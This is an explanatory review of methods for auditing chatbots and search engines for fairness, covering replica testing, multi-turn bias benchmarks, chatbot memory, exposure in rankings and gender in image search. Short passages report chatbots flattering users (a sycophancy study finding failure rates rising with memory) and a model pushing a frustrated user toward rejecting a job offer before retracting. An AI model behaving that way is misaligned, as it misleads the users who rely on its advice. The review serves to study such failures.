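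Harvey and colleagues say that a copy of a chatbot is informative only if the auditor knows which model and system prompt the product uses. If the product has other parts that the auditor can't reproduce, the auditor should not judge the copy on anything those parts affect. For example, Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo was built on a known model but used a calculator for arithmetic, so an auditor should ignore arithmetic mistakes by a copy that has no calculator. Auditors also need to ask the real product some of the same questions and compare the answers.

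Rufus was a poor candidate for copying because its model and system prompt were private, but the researchers tried it as an illustration. They gave GPT-4o mini what may have been Rufus's system prompt and sent it 1,620 prompts. On identical prompts, the copy and Rufus matched more than 90% of the time on whether they gave an unsure answer.

That figure may be less impressive than it sounds, because two unrelated systems that were each unsure 5% of the time would still agree on about 90% of prompts (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). Like the original, the copy was unsure more often when the prompts were in minority dialects, which is more encouraging. But the copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers could not test whether its answers were correct. They could not have used it to find the missing-verb failure, which was the audit's most useful result.

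An auditor who tests the right model may still get the wrong result by testing it outside the chatbot's app. Companies let programmers bypass the app and send requests directly to many of their models through an API. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the app and the API. Across nine benchmarks, scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

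On a test of social bias, the choice of access also changed which OpenAI model looked better.

| | Score through the API | Score in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |

Adding an approximate system prompt to the API requests barely narrowed the gap between the API and the chatbot. Across the five models where the researchers could try it, the average absolute gap fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They could not confirm that the companies used exactly the same model in the API and the chatbot, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models. Outside auditors usually can't confirm this either.

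Testing a chatbot through its API can make it look better or worse than it is in the app, and it is hard to predict which. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to users with delusions or conspiracy theories. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. An auditor therefore can't correct API results by a fixed amount. When the researchers retested one model through the API two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

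A chatbot's app and API may cite mostly different sources when giving shopping advice. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to both less than a second apart. On average, 12.0% of the websites cited in either answer appeared in both answers for ChatGPT, and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of this difference is probably ordinary variation between repeated answers.

Copies are still useful for choosing which questions to try on the real product. They also let an auditor change one component at a time, such as the system prompt, to look for the cause of a fault.

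### Getting more from fewer questions

Another way to save time is to choose each question based on the answers so far. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method of this kind for systems that produce scores, such as a filter that rates how toxic a comment is. For each of two groups, BAFA measures the probability that the filter gives a toxic comment about that group a higher score than a harmless one. The difference between the two probabilities is the fairness gap.

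The auditor starts with a large collection of comments already labelled as toxic or harmless, and proceeds as follows:

1. Send a small sample to the filter and record its scores.
2. Train two small language models to reproduce those scores closely, one with the largest possible gap across the whole collection and the other with the smallest.
3. Use the two gaps as upper and lower limits, with the midpoint as the estimate.
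4. Send the filter the comments on which the two models disagree most, and repeat until the limits are close together.

Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which picks examples at random from each group. The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error below a target.

| System | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
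| Toxicity filter | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxicity filter | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving came from a filter that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased, with a gap of about 0.14. The gaps for GPT-4.1 mini were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.05 would be larger than the gap. BAFA was also less accurate than simpler sampling for about the first 100 queries to GPT-4.1 mini.

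BAFA needs labelled examples and a numerical score for each one, which makes it hard to use on an assistant that replies in prose. Training the small models repeatedly takes a lot of computing power, which small organisations may not have. Hartmann and colleagues describe BAFA as a research prototype and warn that a precise estimate covers only one metric at one moment. BAFA also measures a gap the auditor has chosen in advance, whereas Harvey and colleagues found the missing-verb problem by reading the responses.

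### What has changed in Rufus

Amazon has changed Rufus since Harvey and colleagues tested it. It added a router that sends different kinds of question to different models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova and a custom model. It also gave Rufus a memory of each customer's shopping and stated preferences. In May 2026 it combined Rufus with its voice assistant, Alexa+, under the name Alexa for Shopping.

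Customers had to click an icon to open Rufus, but the new assistant, Alexa for Shopping, appears by default in Amazon's search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Amazon says more than 400 million people used the assistant in a year, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*. That figure presumably includes people who used it as Rufus.

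The 69% error rate therefore describes an old product, but the test is worth repeating. Amazon says the search bar now recognises when a customer is asking a question. Rufus failed at much the same task when it treated "This jacket machine washable?" as a product search. Mistakes could also have worse consequences now, because the assistant can buy things on a customer's behalf. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a British customer asks a shopping agent for red pants, meaning underwear, and gets trousers.

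Repeating the audit would also be harder. An account with no history would show only how the assistant treats new users, so auditors would need sets of accounts with matching purchases and conversations. And if a change of dialect led the router to pick a different model, an outsider would see a worse answer without knowing why.

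## What changes when the audit follows a whole conversation?

OpenAI's study of names covered only the first message of each chat, where a paired test is simple. Later messages are harder to test. Suppose a user called Greg asks a chatbot what pay rise to request. The chatbot suggests 10%, and Greg replies, "Isn't 10% a bit greedy?" If an auditor reruns the conversation under the name Emily and the chatbot suggests 5%, Greg's reply no longer makes sense.

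The name can affect the second reply in two ways. The chatbot may treat Emily differently even when the conversation so far is identical. The name may also change the first reply, which changes what Emily writes next and therefore what the chatbot is responding to. An auditor has to decide whether to block this indirect effect or allow it.

| Method | What stays the same for both users | What can differ |
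|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Every message the user sends | The chatbot's replies |
| Generated follow-ups | The program that plays the user, and its instructions | The replies and the user's later messages |
| Live people | The product and the task | Almost everything else, including the people |

A fixed script blocks much of the indirect effect, but by the fourth message it may have little to do with what the chatbot has said. Generated follow-ups let the indirect effect happen, but the results depend on how realistic the simulated user is. Live people are the most realistic, but nobody can repeat a conversation without remembering the first, so an auditor would have to compare averages over many people, perhaps by giving volunteers accounts with randomly assigned names.

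*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines a script with generated follow-ups. Its simulated user writes its own messages but has set objectives at certain turns, such as mentioning an approaching deadline on turn three. When the researchers repeated conversations, pairs of runs differed about 6.1% of the time in whether they covered the objectives, compared with 18.9% without the set turns.

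They used this method to compare teenage and adult users in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns with ten models. The models did better with teenagers on average, but there were exceptions. For example, the models were 26.7 percentage points less likely with teenagers than with adults to suggest small steps the user could try alone. Each criterion had three scenarios per age group, so across ten models the gap is eight conversations out of 30. It also combines the effects of the user's age and of everything else that was changed in the conversation to suit a teenager.

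### Does bias build up?

*FairMT-Bench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains about 10,000 scripts of five user messages each, based on existing collections of stereotypes and abusive posts. The scripts test a model's statements about social groups, not its treatment of the user, so they contain no cue about the user to vary. In one kind of script, the user mentions Muslims early on and later asks whether "they" are more likely to be terrorists. In another, the user makes biased claims over four turns, then asks a question that draws on them.

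GPT-4 judged the last reply in each conversation. On the stereotype scripts, the share of conversations that ended in a biased reply ranged from 11% (Gemma 7B) to 22% (Llama 3.1 8B). Five of the six models gave biased last replies more often than when they received only the last message. The share of biased replies also rose from turn to turn, and Fan and colleagues concluded that bias accumulates.

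The scripts themselves could produce both results. A message that asks about "them" names no group when it stands alone, so the model has nobody to stereotype. Many of the scripts also end with their most loaded message. One kind, which hints at a group gradually, does not, and bias in those conversations did not peak at the end. The researchers think this is because the third message nudges the model towards a stereotype, while later ones are so blunt that it refuses to answer.

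On a harder set of about 1,000 scripts, 15 models had bias rates of 25% to 83%. These rates overstate the problem because the researchers picked the scripts that their original six models failed most often. Those six have six of the seven highest rates.

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, also reported that the share of biased texts at each turn rose steadily as conversations went on. Across the six kinds of FairMT-Bench script, that share ranged from 22.5% to 67.0% for Mistral 7B and from 25.0% to 45.3% for DeepSeek 7B. But most of their conversations came from those scripts, so the rise is weak support for the earlier finding.

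Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026), in *DyMT-ESB*, found a different pattern using generated follow-ups. They started from 240 stereotypes, such as "women are emotional". For each one, GPT-4o mini wrote an opening message on the topic without stating the stereotype, then wrote each later message to fit the conversation so far. It also judged every reply. The researchers tested six models over five turns and then over ten, and ran the FairMT-Bench scripts on the same models for comparison. The table gives the share of conversations with at least one biased reply in five turns for three of the models.

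| Model | One direct question | FairMT-Bench scripts | Generated follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.3% | 40.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.9% | 45.5% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2% | 48.9% | 18.8% |

The generated conversations were less aggressive and more coherent than the scripted ones. A judge model gave them average coherence scores of 4.6 to 5.0 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.5 for the scripted conversations. Llama refused to answer at least once in 63% of the scripted conversations but in only 1% of the generated ones. The researchers also applied a separate safety filter, which would have stopped most of the scripted conversations by the fifth turn, so users of a product with such a filter might never reach the later turns.

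The share of biased replies in the generated conversations rose and fell with no consistent trend. Bias often disappeared after one reply, but it later came back in 5% to 10% of all conversations, depending on the model. For the three models in the table, roughly three in ten conversations contained any bias by the tenth turn, so bias returned in about a third of those.

Between 8% and 11% of conversations had their first biased reply after turn five. A five-turn test would have missed these, but they do not show that models get worse as they go on. If every reply has the same chance *p* of being biased, independently of the others, the share of conversations with at least one biased reply in *n* turns is

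1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

which rises with *n* even though *p* never changes. Gemma's 20% after five turns would become 36% after ten. The actual increase was about 10 points, smaller than a constant rate would produce.

The two benchmarks differ in more than how they produce the user's messages, so comparing them can't show why their patterns differ. The most likely explanation is that bias depends more on what the user says than on how long the conversation has lasted. A user who keeps pushing towards a stereotype will probably see more of it. Neither benchmark shows how common bias is in everyday use, because both steer every conversation towards a stereotype. Hida and colleagues also tested mostly small models. They checked the judge against their own ratings of only 125 replies and found moderate agreement.

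### Counting replies or conversations

The choice of measure can decide which of two chatbots looks fairer. In this invented example, each chatbot has four conversations of five replies, and a filled circle marks a biased reply.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | ○ ● ● ● ● | ○ ● ○ ○ ○ |
| Conversation 2 | ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ | ○ ○ ○ ● ○ |
| Conversation 3 | ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ | ● ○ ○ ○ ○ |
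| Conversation 4 | ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ | ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ |
| Biased replies | 4 of 20 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Conversations with any bias | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Biased last replies | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

Chatbot B looks better by the share of biased replies and much worse by the share of conversations affected. An auditor who judged only the last reply, as Fan and colleagues did, would give it a perfect score. Which chatbot is worse depends on the harm. A single insult may drive someone away, so the share of conversations affected matters for insults. In careers advice, a long run of biased replies may do more damage than a single one that the chatbot soon corrects.

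An audit that checks only the last reply can also miss a mistake that the chatbot made earlier and then took back. In one ImpactBench conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra helped a simulated user weigh up a job offer, but when the user became frustrated, it told them to turn the offer down. It later said it had been too certain and went back to discussing the pros and cons. A real user might have left before that correction.

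The share of conversations with any bias also depends on how long people talk. If 4% of replies are biased, a conversation of five replies has about an 18% chance of including one, and a conversation of ten has about a 34% chance. Suppose a chatbot often misunderstands one group's dialect, so people in that group have to rephrase their questions and have longer conversations. They would get more biased replies than other users even if the rate per reply were the same for everyone. An auditor who cut every conversation off at five replies would miss this difference.

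### What a chatbot remembers

A chatbot with memory saves notes about its users and adds some of them to later conversations. If a user mentions once that she is a single mother with two jobs, the chatbot may have that information when she asks about something unrelated a month later. It may also save guesses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of inferring that someone is "likely low income". A wrong guess can affect every later interaction, and the person may not know there is anything to correct.

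Memory lets an auditor avoid part of the replay problem. The auditor can open two accounts, reveal a different cue about the user in each, and then start a new session in both with the same request. The first replies are comparable because neither user has yet responded to anything in the new session. A third account with no history would show what memory changes for everyone.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested 15 models in a similar way, but put a description of the user into the system prompt instead of letting it build up over several sessions. They wrote two versions of each of 30 fictional users, one with money and connections and one without. The models then answered a test of emotional understanding. One question asks what Kevin is most likely to feel when he unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the correct answer is joy. The user's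 circumstances don't change that answer, and the researchers removed questions whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's background.

| Model | No memory | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Seven of the models had a statistically significant gap between the two kinds of user. Six did better for the advantaged users and one, Qwen2.5, did better for the disadvantaged users. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, having any profile mattered far more than which profile it was. The gaps are small in absolute terms. The test had 33 questions left, so DeepSeek-R1's gap of 5 points amounts to fewer than two questions.

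The paired profiles differed in many ways at once, so Fang and colleagues ran another experiment with 81 profiles that varied only in gender, age, religion and ethnicity. Claude 3.7 gave women and non-binary users significantly worse emotional advice than men, while a small Qwen 3 model did better for women and non-binary users. As in the Chilean surname test, the direction of the bias depended on the model.

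In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models and three memory systems as memories built up over 100 turns. The simulated user asked ordinary exam-style questions, and another model rewrote some of them to include prejudiced remarks, such as blaming a setback at work on a particular group. Every 20 turns, the researchers asked the model to make decisions, such as predicting the salaries of people who differed only in a characteristic like race. The model could consult its memory during these checks but could not add to it, so the audit did not affect later results.

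Bias in the decisions grew over time and spread to unrelated groups. Attaching a fairness label to each exchange before storing it cut the growth by more than half and worked much better than a general instruction to be fair. Since the researchers kept adding prejudiced remarks, some growth is unsurprising. The experiment shows that a memory system can carry one user's prejudices into decisions about other people, but not that the system would treat that user unfairly.

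Memories can also distort answers even when no prejudice is involved. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tested for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and found an average failure rate of 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. The memories were true and came from ordinary use. The tests did not compare groups, so they don't show whether some users' memories cause more of these failures than others'.

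### Why the scores need a stated protocol

The 2024 and 2026 papers both report FairMT-Bench results for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows its bias rates on the five kinds of script that appear in both.

| What the script does | Fan and colleagues | Hida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to a group only by a pronoun | 19.7% | 51.3% |
| Tries to trick the model past its safeguards | 6.7% | 21.3% |
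| Supplies biased claims, then asks about them | 51.3% | 91.3% |
| Insists that a refusal was a mistake | 32.7% | 73.3% |
| Demands a fixed format | 9.7% | 7.5% |
| Average | 24.0% | 48.9% |

The average doubled although the model and the scripts were nominally the same. The 2024 figures count only biased last replies, while the 2026 figures count conversations with a biased reply on any turn. The tests also used different judges, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and the later test used a smaller sample of stereotypes and allowed longer answers. Because of these differences, the higher average does not by itself show that Llama became more biased.

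Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, argue that scores from interactive tests can't be compared unless researchers describe the conditions that produced them. They call a test interactive only if what the system encounters next depends on what it did before, so by their definition a fixed script doesn't qualify, however many turns it has. They want each test to come with a protocol that specifies:

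- the state in which the conversation starts
- what the system can do and see
- how the user or other counterpart behaves
- when the conversation stops
- what is left to chance
- what the system keeps from one run to the next, and when the tester resets it.

They also recommend checking whether the conclusions hold with a different simulated user or judge. This makes testing more expensive, and they accept that a fixed set of questions is still better when the test isn't meant to measure interaction. They warn against everyone adopting the same protocol, because developers could tune their systems to one simulated user without improving them for anyone else.

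Beyond the items in this general list, a fairness audit should state how the chatbot gets the user cue and whether the simulated user is given it too. If the program playing Emily is given her name, it may write more politely or give up sooner than the program playing Greg, and the auditor could mistake the simulator's stereotypes for the chatbot's.

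## How can a search engine be audited for fairness?

A search for "plumber" can be unfair to three groups of people. The person searching may get less useful results than someone else would. A good plumber may appear so far down the page that nobody calls her. The pictures may show only men, and people who see them may start to think of plumbing as a man's job.

Each kind of unfairness requires different evidence. To learn whether searchers get equal service, an auditor needs records of what they did with the results. To learn whether businesses such as plumbers get fair exposure, the auditor has to estimate how much attention each position on the page attracts. To learn whether image results represent people fairly, somebody has to count who appears in them. A change that helps one of these groups can also harm another, as when a search engine moves a less relevant business up the page and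 searchers get worse results.

### The 2017 audit of Bing

In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) studied whether Microsoft's search engine Bing served some age groups, or one sex, better than others. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft and could use Bing's logs. They took two weeks of searches from February 2016 by people in the US using desktop or laptop computers. After cleaning the data, they had 32 million views of results pages by 4 million people who had given their age and sex when they registered.

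The researchers also predicted each person's age and sex from their searches, and discarded the data if the prediction did not match the registration. This removes false registrations, but it also removes people whose searches are unusual for their age or sex, and a search engine may serve those people worst.

Nobody had asked the users whether they were satisfied, so the researchers relied on four signals:

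- **Page click count**, the number of results the user clicked.
- **Successful click count**, the number of clicks after which the user spent more than 30 seconds on the page.
- **Reformulation rate**, the share of queries that the user followed with a reworded version.
- **Graded utility**, an estimate of satisfaction on four levels, based on the outcome of the search and the effort it took.

Older users had better scores on all four signals, while men and women had about the same scores. The age differences alone do not show that Bing was failing young people.

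Comparing the groups is difficult because young and old people searched for different things. Navigational queries, which people type to reach a particular website, are among the easiest to answer. The researchers give a figure of 30% for navigational queries among older users and 13% among younger ones. The example below assumes that these are the shares of each group's searches and that Bing answers both groups equally well. Its success rates are invented.

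| | Older users | Younger users |
|---|---|---|
| Navigational queries | 30% | 13% |
| Success on navigational queries | 90% | 90% |
| Success on other queries | 60% | 60% |
| Success overall | 69% | 64% |

The 5-point gap comes entirely from differences in what people asked. Such differences could also hide unfairness, if the group that Bing served worse asked easier questions.

The signals can also mean different things for different people. A slow reader might need 40 seconds to find out that a page is useless, and the audit would count that click as a success. Averaging over all users is another problem, because small groups barely affect the result. If people over fifty make 10% of searches and their success rate falls by 20 points, the overall rate falls by only 2 points.

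### Three ways to make the comparison fairer

Mehrotra and colleagues first tried context matching, which compares only searches that are nearly identical:

1. Keep only navigational queries, because their meaning is usually clear.
2. Keep only queries for which every group had viewed the results at least ten times.
3. For each query, find the result on which the most searches ended successfully, and discard searches that did not end there.
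4. Keep only searches that returned the same results page, up to the first eight results.

This left 1.2 million page views, less than 4% of the original data. The differences between age groups became much smaller, and there was still no apparent difference between men and women.

Context matching has a serious limitation, though. The researchers kept only searches that ended with a successful click, so if Bing had left younger users with nothing useful twice as often as older ones, the matched data would hardly have shown it. The last filter also removes any case in which Bing gave two groups different results for the same query.

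They next built a statistical model that could include harder queries. It predicts a score *Y*, such as the number of successful clicks, from the difficulty *X* of the query:

expected *Y* = *f*<sup>−1</sup>(α + β*X*)

Here *f*<sup>−1</sup> is a standard function that suits the type of score, and α and β differ for each combination of age group, sex and topic. The model can therefore estimate how a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old would score on equally difficult queries about the same topic. Sex again made little difference. Older users scored slightly higher on all four signals, and the gap in successful clicks was wider on difficult queries.

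This model cannot identify what a person meant by a query. A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old who both search for "retirement planning" probably want different advice, so a page that suits one may be useless to the other.

The last method estimates differences in satisfaction directly. The researchers paired searches for the same query by people from different groups and labelled one person as more satisfied only if the evidence was strong. If only one person had reworded the query, they labelled the other as more satisfied. Otherwise, the more satisfied person needed a lead of more than 0.4 in graded utility (which runs from −1 to 1), more than two extra successful clicks, or smaller leads in both. The researchers set these thresholds at 2.5 times the largest effect they thought demographic differences alone could have.

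For every pair of age groups, the probability that the older person was more satisfied was close to 50%, though it was slightly higher when the groups were further apart in age. But the method treats rewording a query as a sign of dissatisfaction. If young people reword queries more readily whatever they think of the results, the method would underestimate their satisfaction.

Together, the three methods make a good case that most of the original age gap did not come from Bing serving young people worse, but they leave a small gap unexplained. Mehrotra and colleagues found the same gap in a competing search engine, using a week of data from 2011 that recorded clicks but not the other signals. They concluded that the cause was probably an unmodelled difference between the groups, since two companies had developed the engines independently. That is plausible, but both engines could also have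 had the same fault. For example, an engine that learns from clicks will learn mostly from its largest groups, and people aged 35 and over made up about 86% of the users in the Bing data.

### What has followed the Bing audit

The Bing audit is now mainly useful for its methods. It covered only age and sex, fewer than 1% of the users were under 18, and Bing was a very different product in 2016. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis, because the data is not public, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes.

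A search engine's average success rate can hide its failures for small groups. In *Towards Group-aware Search Success*, Wu, Mitra and Craswell (2024) proposed a measure of success that requires every demographic group to get satisfactory results. Suppose a search box has room for one suggested query, and 90 of every 100 people who type "football" want American football scores, while the other ten want soccer scores. A search engine that always suggests American football succeeds 90% of the time on average, but never for the people who want soccer scores. Varying the suggestion would lower the average but give both groups some chance of seeing the one they want. The researchers tested their measure on one dataset of query suggestions and one of film recommendations, so their results don't show how fairly any working search engine treats its users.

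A later Pew Research Center study of AI-written answers, discussed below, used people's browsing records but did not compare demographic groups.

### How a small difference in relevance becomes a large one in attention

For the people and websites that want to be found, the scarce resource is attention, and most of it goes to the top of the page. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, measured this as exposure, meaning the share of searchers who look at a result in a given position. They assumed that exposure in position *j* is proportional to

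1 / log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *j*)

so the second result gets 63% as much as the first, and the third gets 50%. Their example is a website that shows employers six software engineers. A relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of employers would consider the applicant relevant.

| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
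| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's average relevance is 0.79 and the women's is 0.76, a difference of only about 4%. The site ranks everyone correctly by relevance, but the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, so the women get 45% less. (Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30%, but their formula gives 45%.)

If exposure were proportional to relevance, the men would average 0.56 and the women 0.54. No fixed order can achieve this, but a site can come close by showing different employers different orders. Singh and Joachims worked out how to choose the probability of each order so that the groups' average exposures meet a fairness rule while the ranking stays as useful to employers as possible. In a nearly identical example, a rule giving men and women equal average exposure lowered their measure of usefulness by only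 0.4%.

Equal exposure makes the ranking only slightly less useful here because the applicants are nearly equally relevant. If almost no employer wanted the women, an equal-exposure rule would still give them about half the prominent places. A rule that ties exposure to relevance avoids this, but it needs a fair measure of relevance. Singh and Joachims point out that the men's slight lead could exist because 3% of employers are biased against women, and their method does not correct that.

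### Taking turns at the top

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, applied a similar idea to individuals, and looked at many searches instead of one. If person *i* has received total attention *A<sub>i</sub>* over a series of searches, and has had total relevance *R<sub>i</sub>* in them, the ratio *A<sub>i</sub>*/*R<sub>i</sub>* should be the same for everyone. With both quantities scaled to add up to the same total, the unfairness of the series is

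the sum of |*A<sub>i</sub>* − *R<sub>i</sub>*| over all the people ranked.

Suppose two equally good flats are for rent, and the one listed first gets 70% of the attention. After ten searches with the flats in the same order, the first flat has had 7 units of attention and the second has had 3, when each deserved 5. The unfairness is 2 + 2, or 4, and it grows with every search. If the flats swap places after each search, the unfairness is zero after every second search.

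The researchers tested this on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. When listings were ranked by relevance as usual, unfairness rose steadily through thousands of simulated searches. When a program moved listings up to make up for attention they had missed, unfairness no longer grew significantly. The program was less effective when there were limits on how far it could depart from the best ranking. People who appear in few searches are harder to compensate because they have to wait longer.

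Biega and colleagues simulated the attention, so their tests show that the arithmetic works on realistic ratings, but not that hosts would get fairer bookings. Position also doesn't fully predict what people look at. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that results that stand out visually, as a listing with a large coloured label might, draw more attention than their position predicts. An auditor who has click records or can track people's eyes should use that data instead of a formula.

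Searchers may not like a fairer ranking. In *Users' Perception of Search Engine Biases and Satisfaction*, Han, Shah and Saelid (2021) showed people a real page of ten Bing results beside an altered page with more varied results. Overall, people preferred the original, mostly because it seemed more relevant and consistent. The positions of the new results also affected people's choices, so varying the results in some positions might bother searchers less than in others.

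### Who appears in image results

Researchers usually audit who appears in search results by counting the people shown and comparing the count with some standard. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, downloaded the top 100 Google images for a range of occupations in 2013 and compared the results for 45 of those occupations with US employment statistics. They estimated that if half the workers in an occupation were women, about 45% of the images would show women. They also found weaker evidence that the results exaggerated stereotypes, so that if most workers in an occupation were men, the share of men in the images was even higher.

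Counting the women and men in image results does not show how they are portrayed. Many of the women in the results for construction workers were sexualised models who almost certainly did not work in construction. More generally, people rated pictures as less professional when the person's sex was unusual for the occupation. The lower ratings could reflect the pictures themselves or the raters' prejudices.

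For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues collected 100 Google images for each of 3,495 categories of people, from "doctor" to "neighbour", and hired 6,392 people to label the faces. They could match 685 of the categories to occupations in official statistics. On average, the workforce in these occupations was about 54% male, while the faces in the images were about 57.5% male. Gender associations in the text of Google News were balanced on average. The images date from August 2020.

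Results also vary with the search engine and the wording of the query. *Representativeness and face-ism* (2022) compared Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex on how many women appeared and on how much of each picture a person's face took up. It found significant bias against women in 13 of 24 comparisons, significant bias against men in 4 and no significant difference in 7. On Google and Baidu, searching for "intelligent person" instead of "person" worsened women's representation.

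Tests in other languages need care because the search term itself can specify a gender. The Spanish word "doctor" is masculine, so a page full of men might be a correct answer. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022), which ran searches from 37 countries, used the word for "person" because *la persona* can refer to a man or a woman.

### Do the pictures change what people believe?

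Kay and colleagues tested this by altering the results. They asked people what percentage of workers in an occupation were women, waited two weeks, showed them a set of images with a chosen balance of men and women, and asked again. The images accounted for about 7% of the second answer, much less than the first answer did. For example, someone who had said 30% and then saw images in which 80% of the people were women might say roughly 33% or 34%.

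That is a small shift after viewing a single page of eight pictures. Kay and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure might have a larger effect, but they asked their second question immediately after showing the pictures and did not test whether the shift lasted.

Guilbeault and colleagues compared pictures with text in an experiment with 423 people. Two groups searched for occupations, one using Google Images and the other Google News. Each person in these groups searched for 22 occupations and uploaded a description of each one. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women, on a scale from −1 (women) to 1 (men).

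People who had searched for images gave ratings that averaged 0.06 further from zero than those of people who had searched for text. The text group did not differ significantly from the control group. The difference between image and text searches was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", whose average rating was −0.32 after searching for text and −0.62 after searching for images. The image group also showed more bias than the control group on a test of unconscious associations, but the researchers call that result only suggestive.

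Kay and colleagues' experiment is the better evidence about ranking because they changed which pictures people saw. In Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, participants chose the pictures themselves, so the effect combines what Google offered with what people picked. Those choices probably matter, because when Kay and colleagues asked participants to choose an image for a presentation, participants tended to pick someone of the usual sex for the occupation. They also rated results higher when they matched the stereotype. This fits the complaints one company received about its altered "CEO" results. A search engine that learns from clicks could therefore reinforce a stereotype even if its first results were balanced.

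### When the search engine writes the answer

Google now often places an AI Overview, a short answer written by a language model, above its links. This weakens the methods described so far, because people who read the answer may not click any links.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center, including nearly 69,000 different Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview.

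| What people did next | Pages without an AI Overview | Pages with one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 15% | 8% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | – | 1% |
| Ended their browsing session | 16% | 26% |

Someone who leaves without clicking may have found the answer or given up, and the records do not show which. Click counts could also mislead an auditor when one group gets overviews more often than another. At these rates, a group that gets an overview on 40% of its searches would click a result about 12% of the time, and a group that gets one on 10% would click about 14% of the time, even if both were equally satisfied. Full questions and longer queries produced overviews more often, so a difference in how groups phrase their searches could be enough to create such a gap.

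The difference in clicks remained when Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the wording of queries and each person's habits. But they didn't run an experiment, so they cannot say that the overviews caused people to click less. They also collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one recorded.

A citation in an overview brings a website few visitors, and it doesn't guarantee much influence on the answer either. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real queries to several systems and compared each answer with the sources it cited. Wikipedia contributed disproportionately to the text, while social media and discussion forums contributed up to 22 percentage points less than their citations implied. An auditor could now measure at least three stages of exposure: whether the system cites a site,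 how much of the site's content reaches the answer, and whether anyone visits.

### Do these audits compare users?

Other recent audits of AI-written search answers examine accuracy, sources or stability. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) sent Google 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care. Google showed an AI Overview for 84% of them. For 322 questions, it also showed a featured snippet, a passage copied from a web page, and the two answers were inconsistent in about a third of these cases. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets advised consulting a medical professional.

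These faults could harm any parent, so they are evidence of unfair treatment only if some parents are more likely to receive them. The researchers repeated their searches from five locations and found no significant differences, but they used no accounts and did not vary who the user seemed to be. They also rephrased some questions to ask whether something was "safe" or "unsafe", and the answers did not simply follow the wording.

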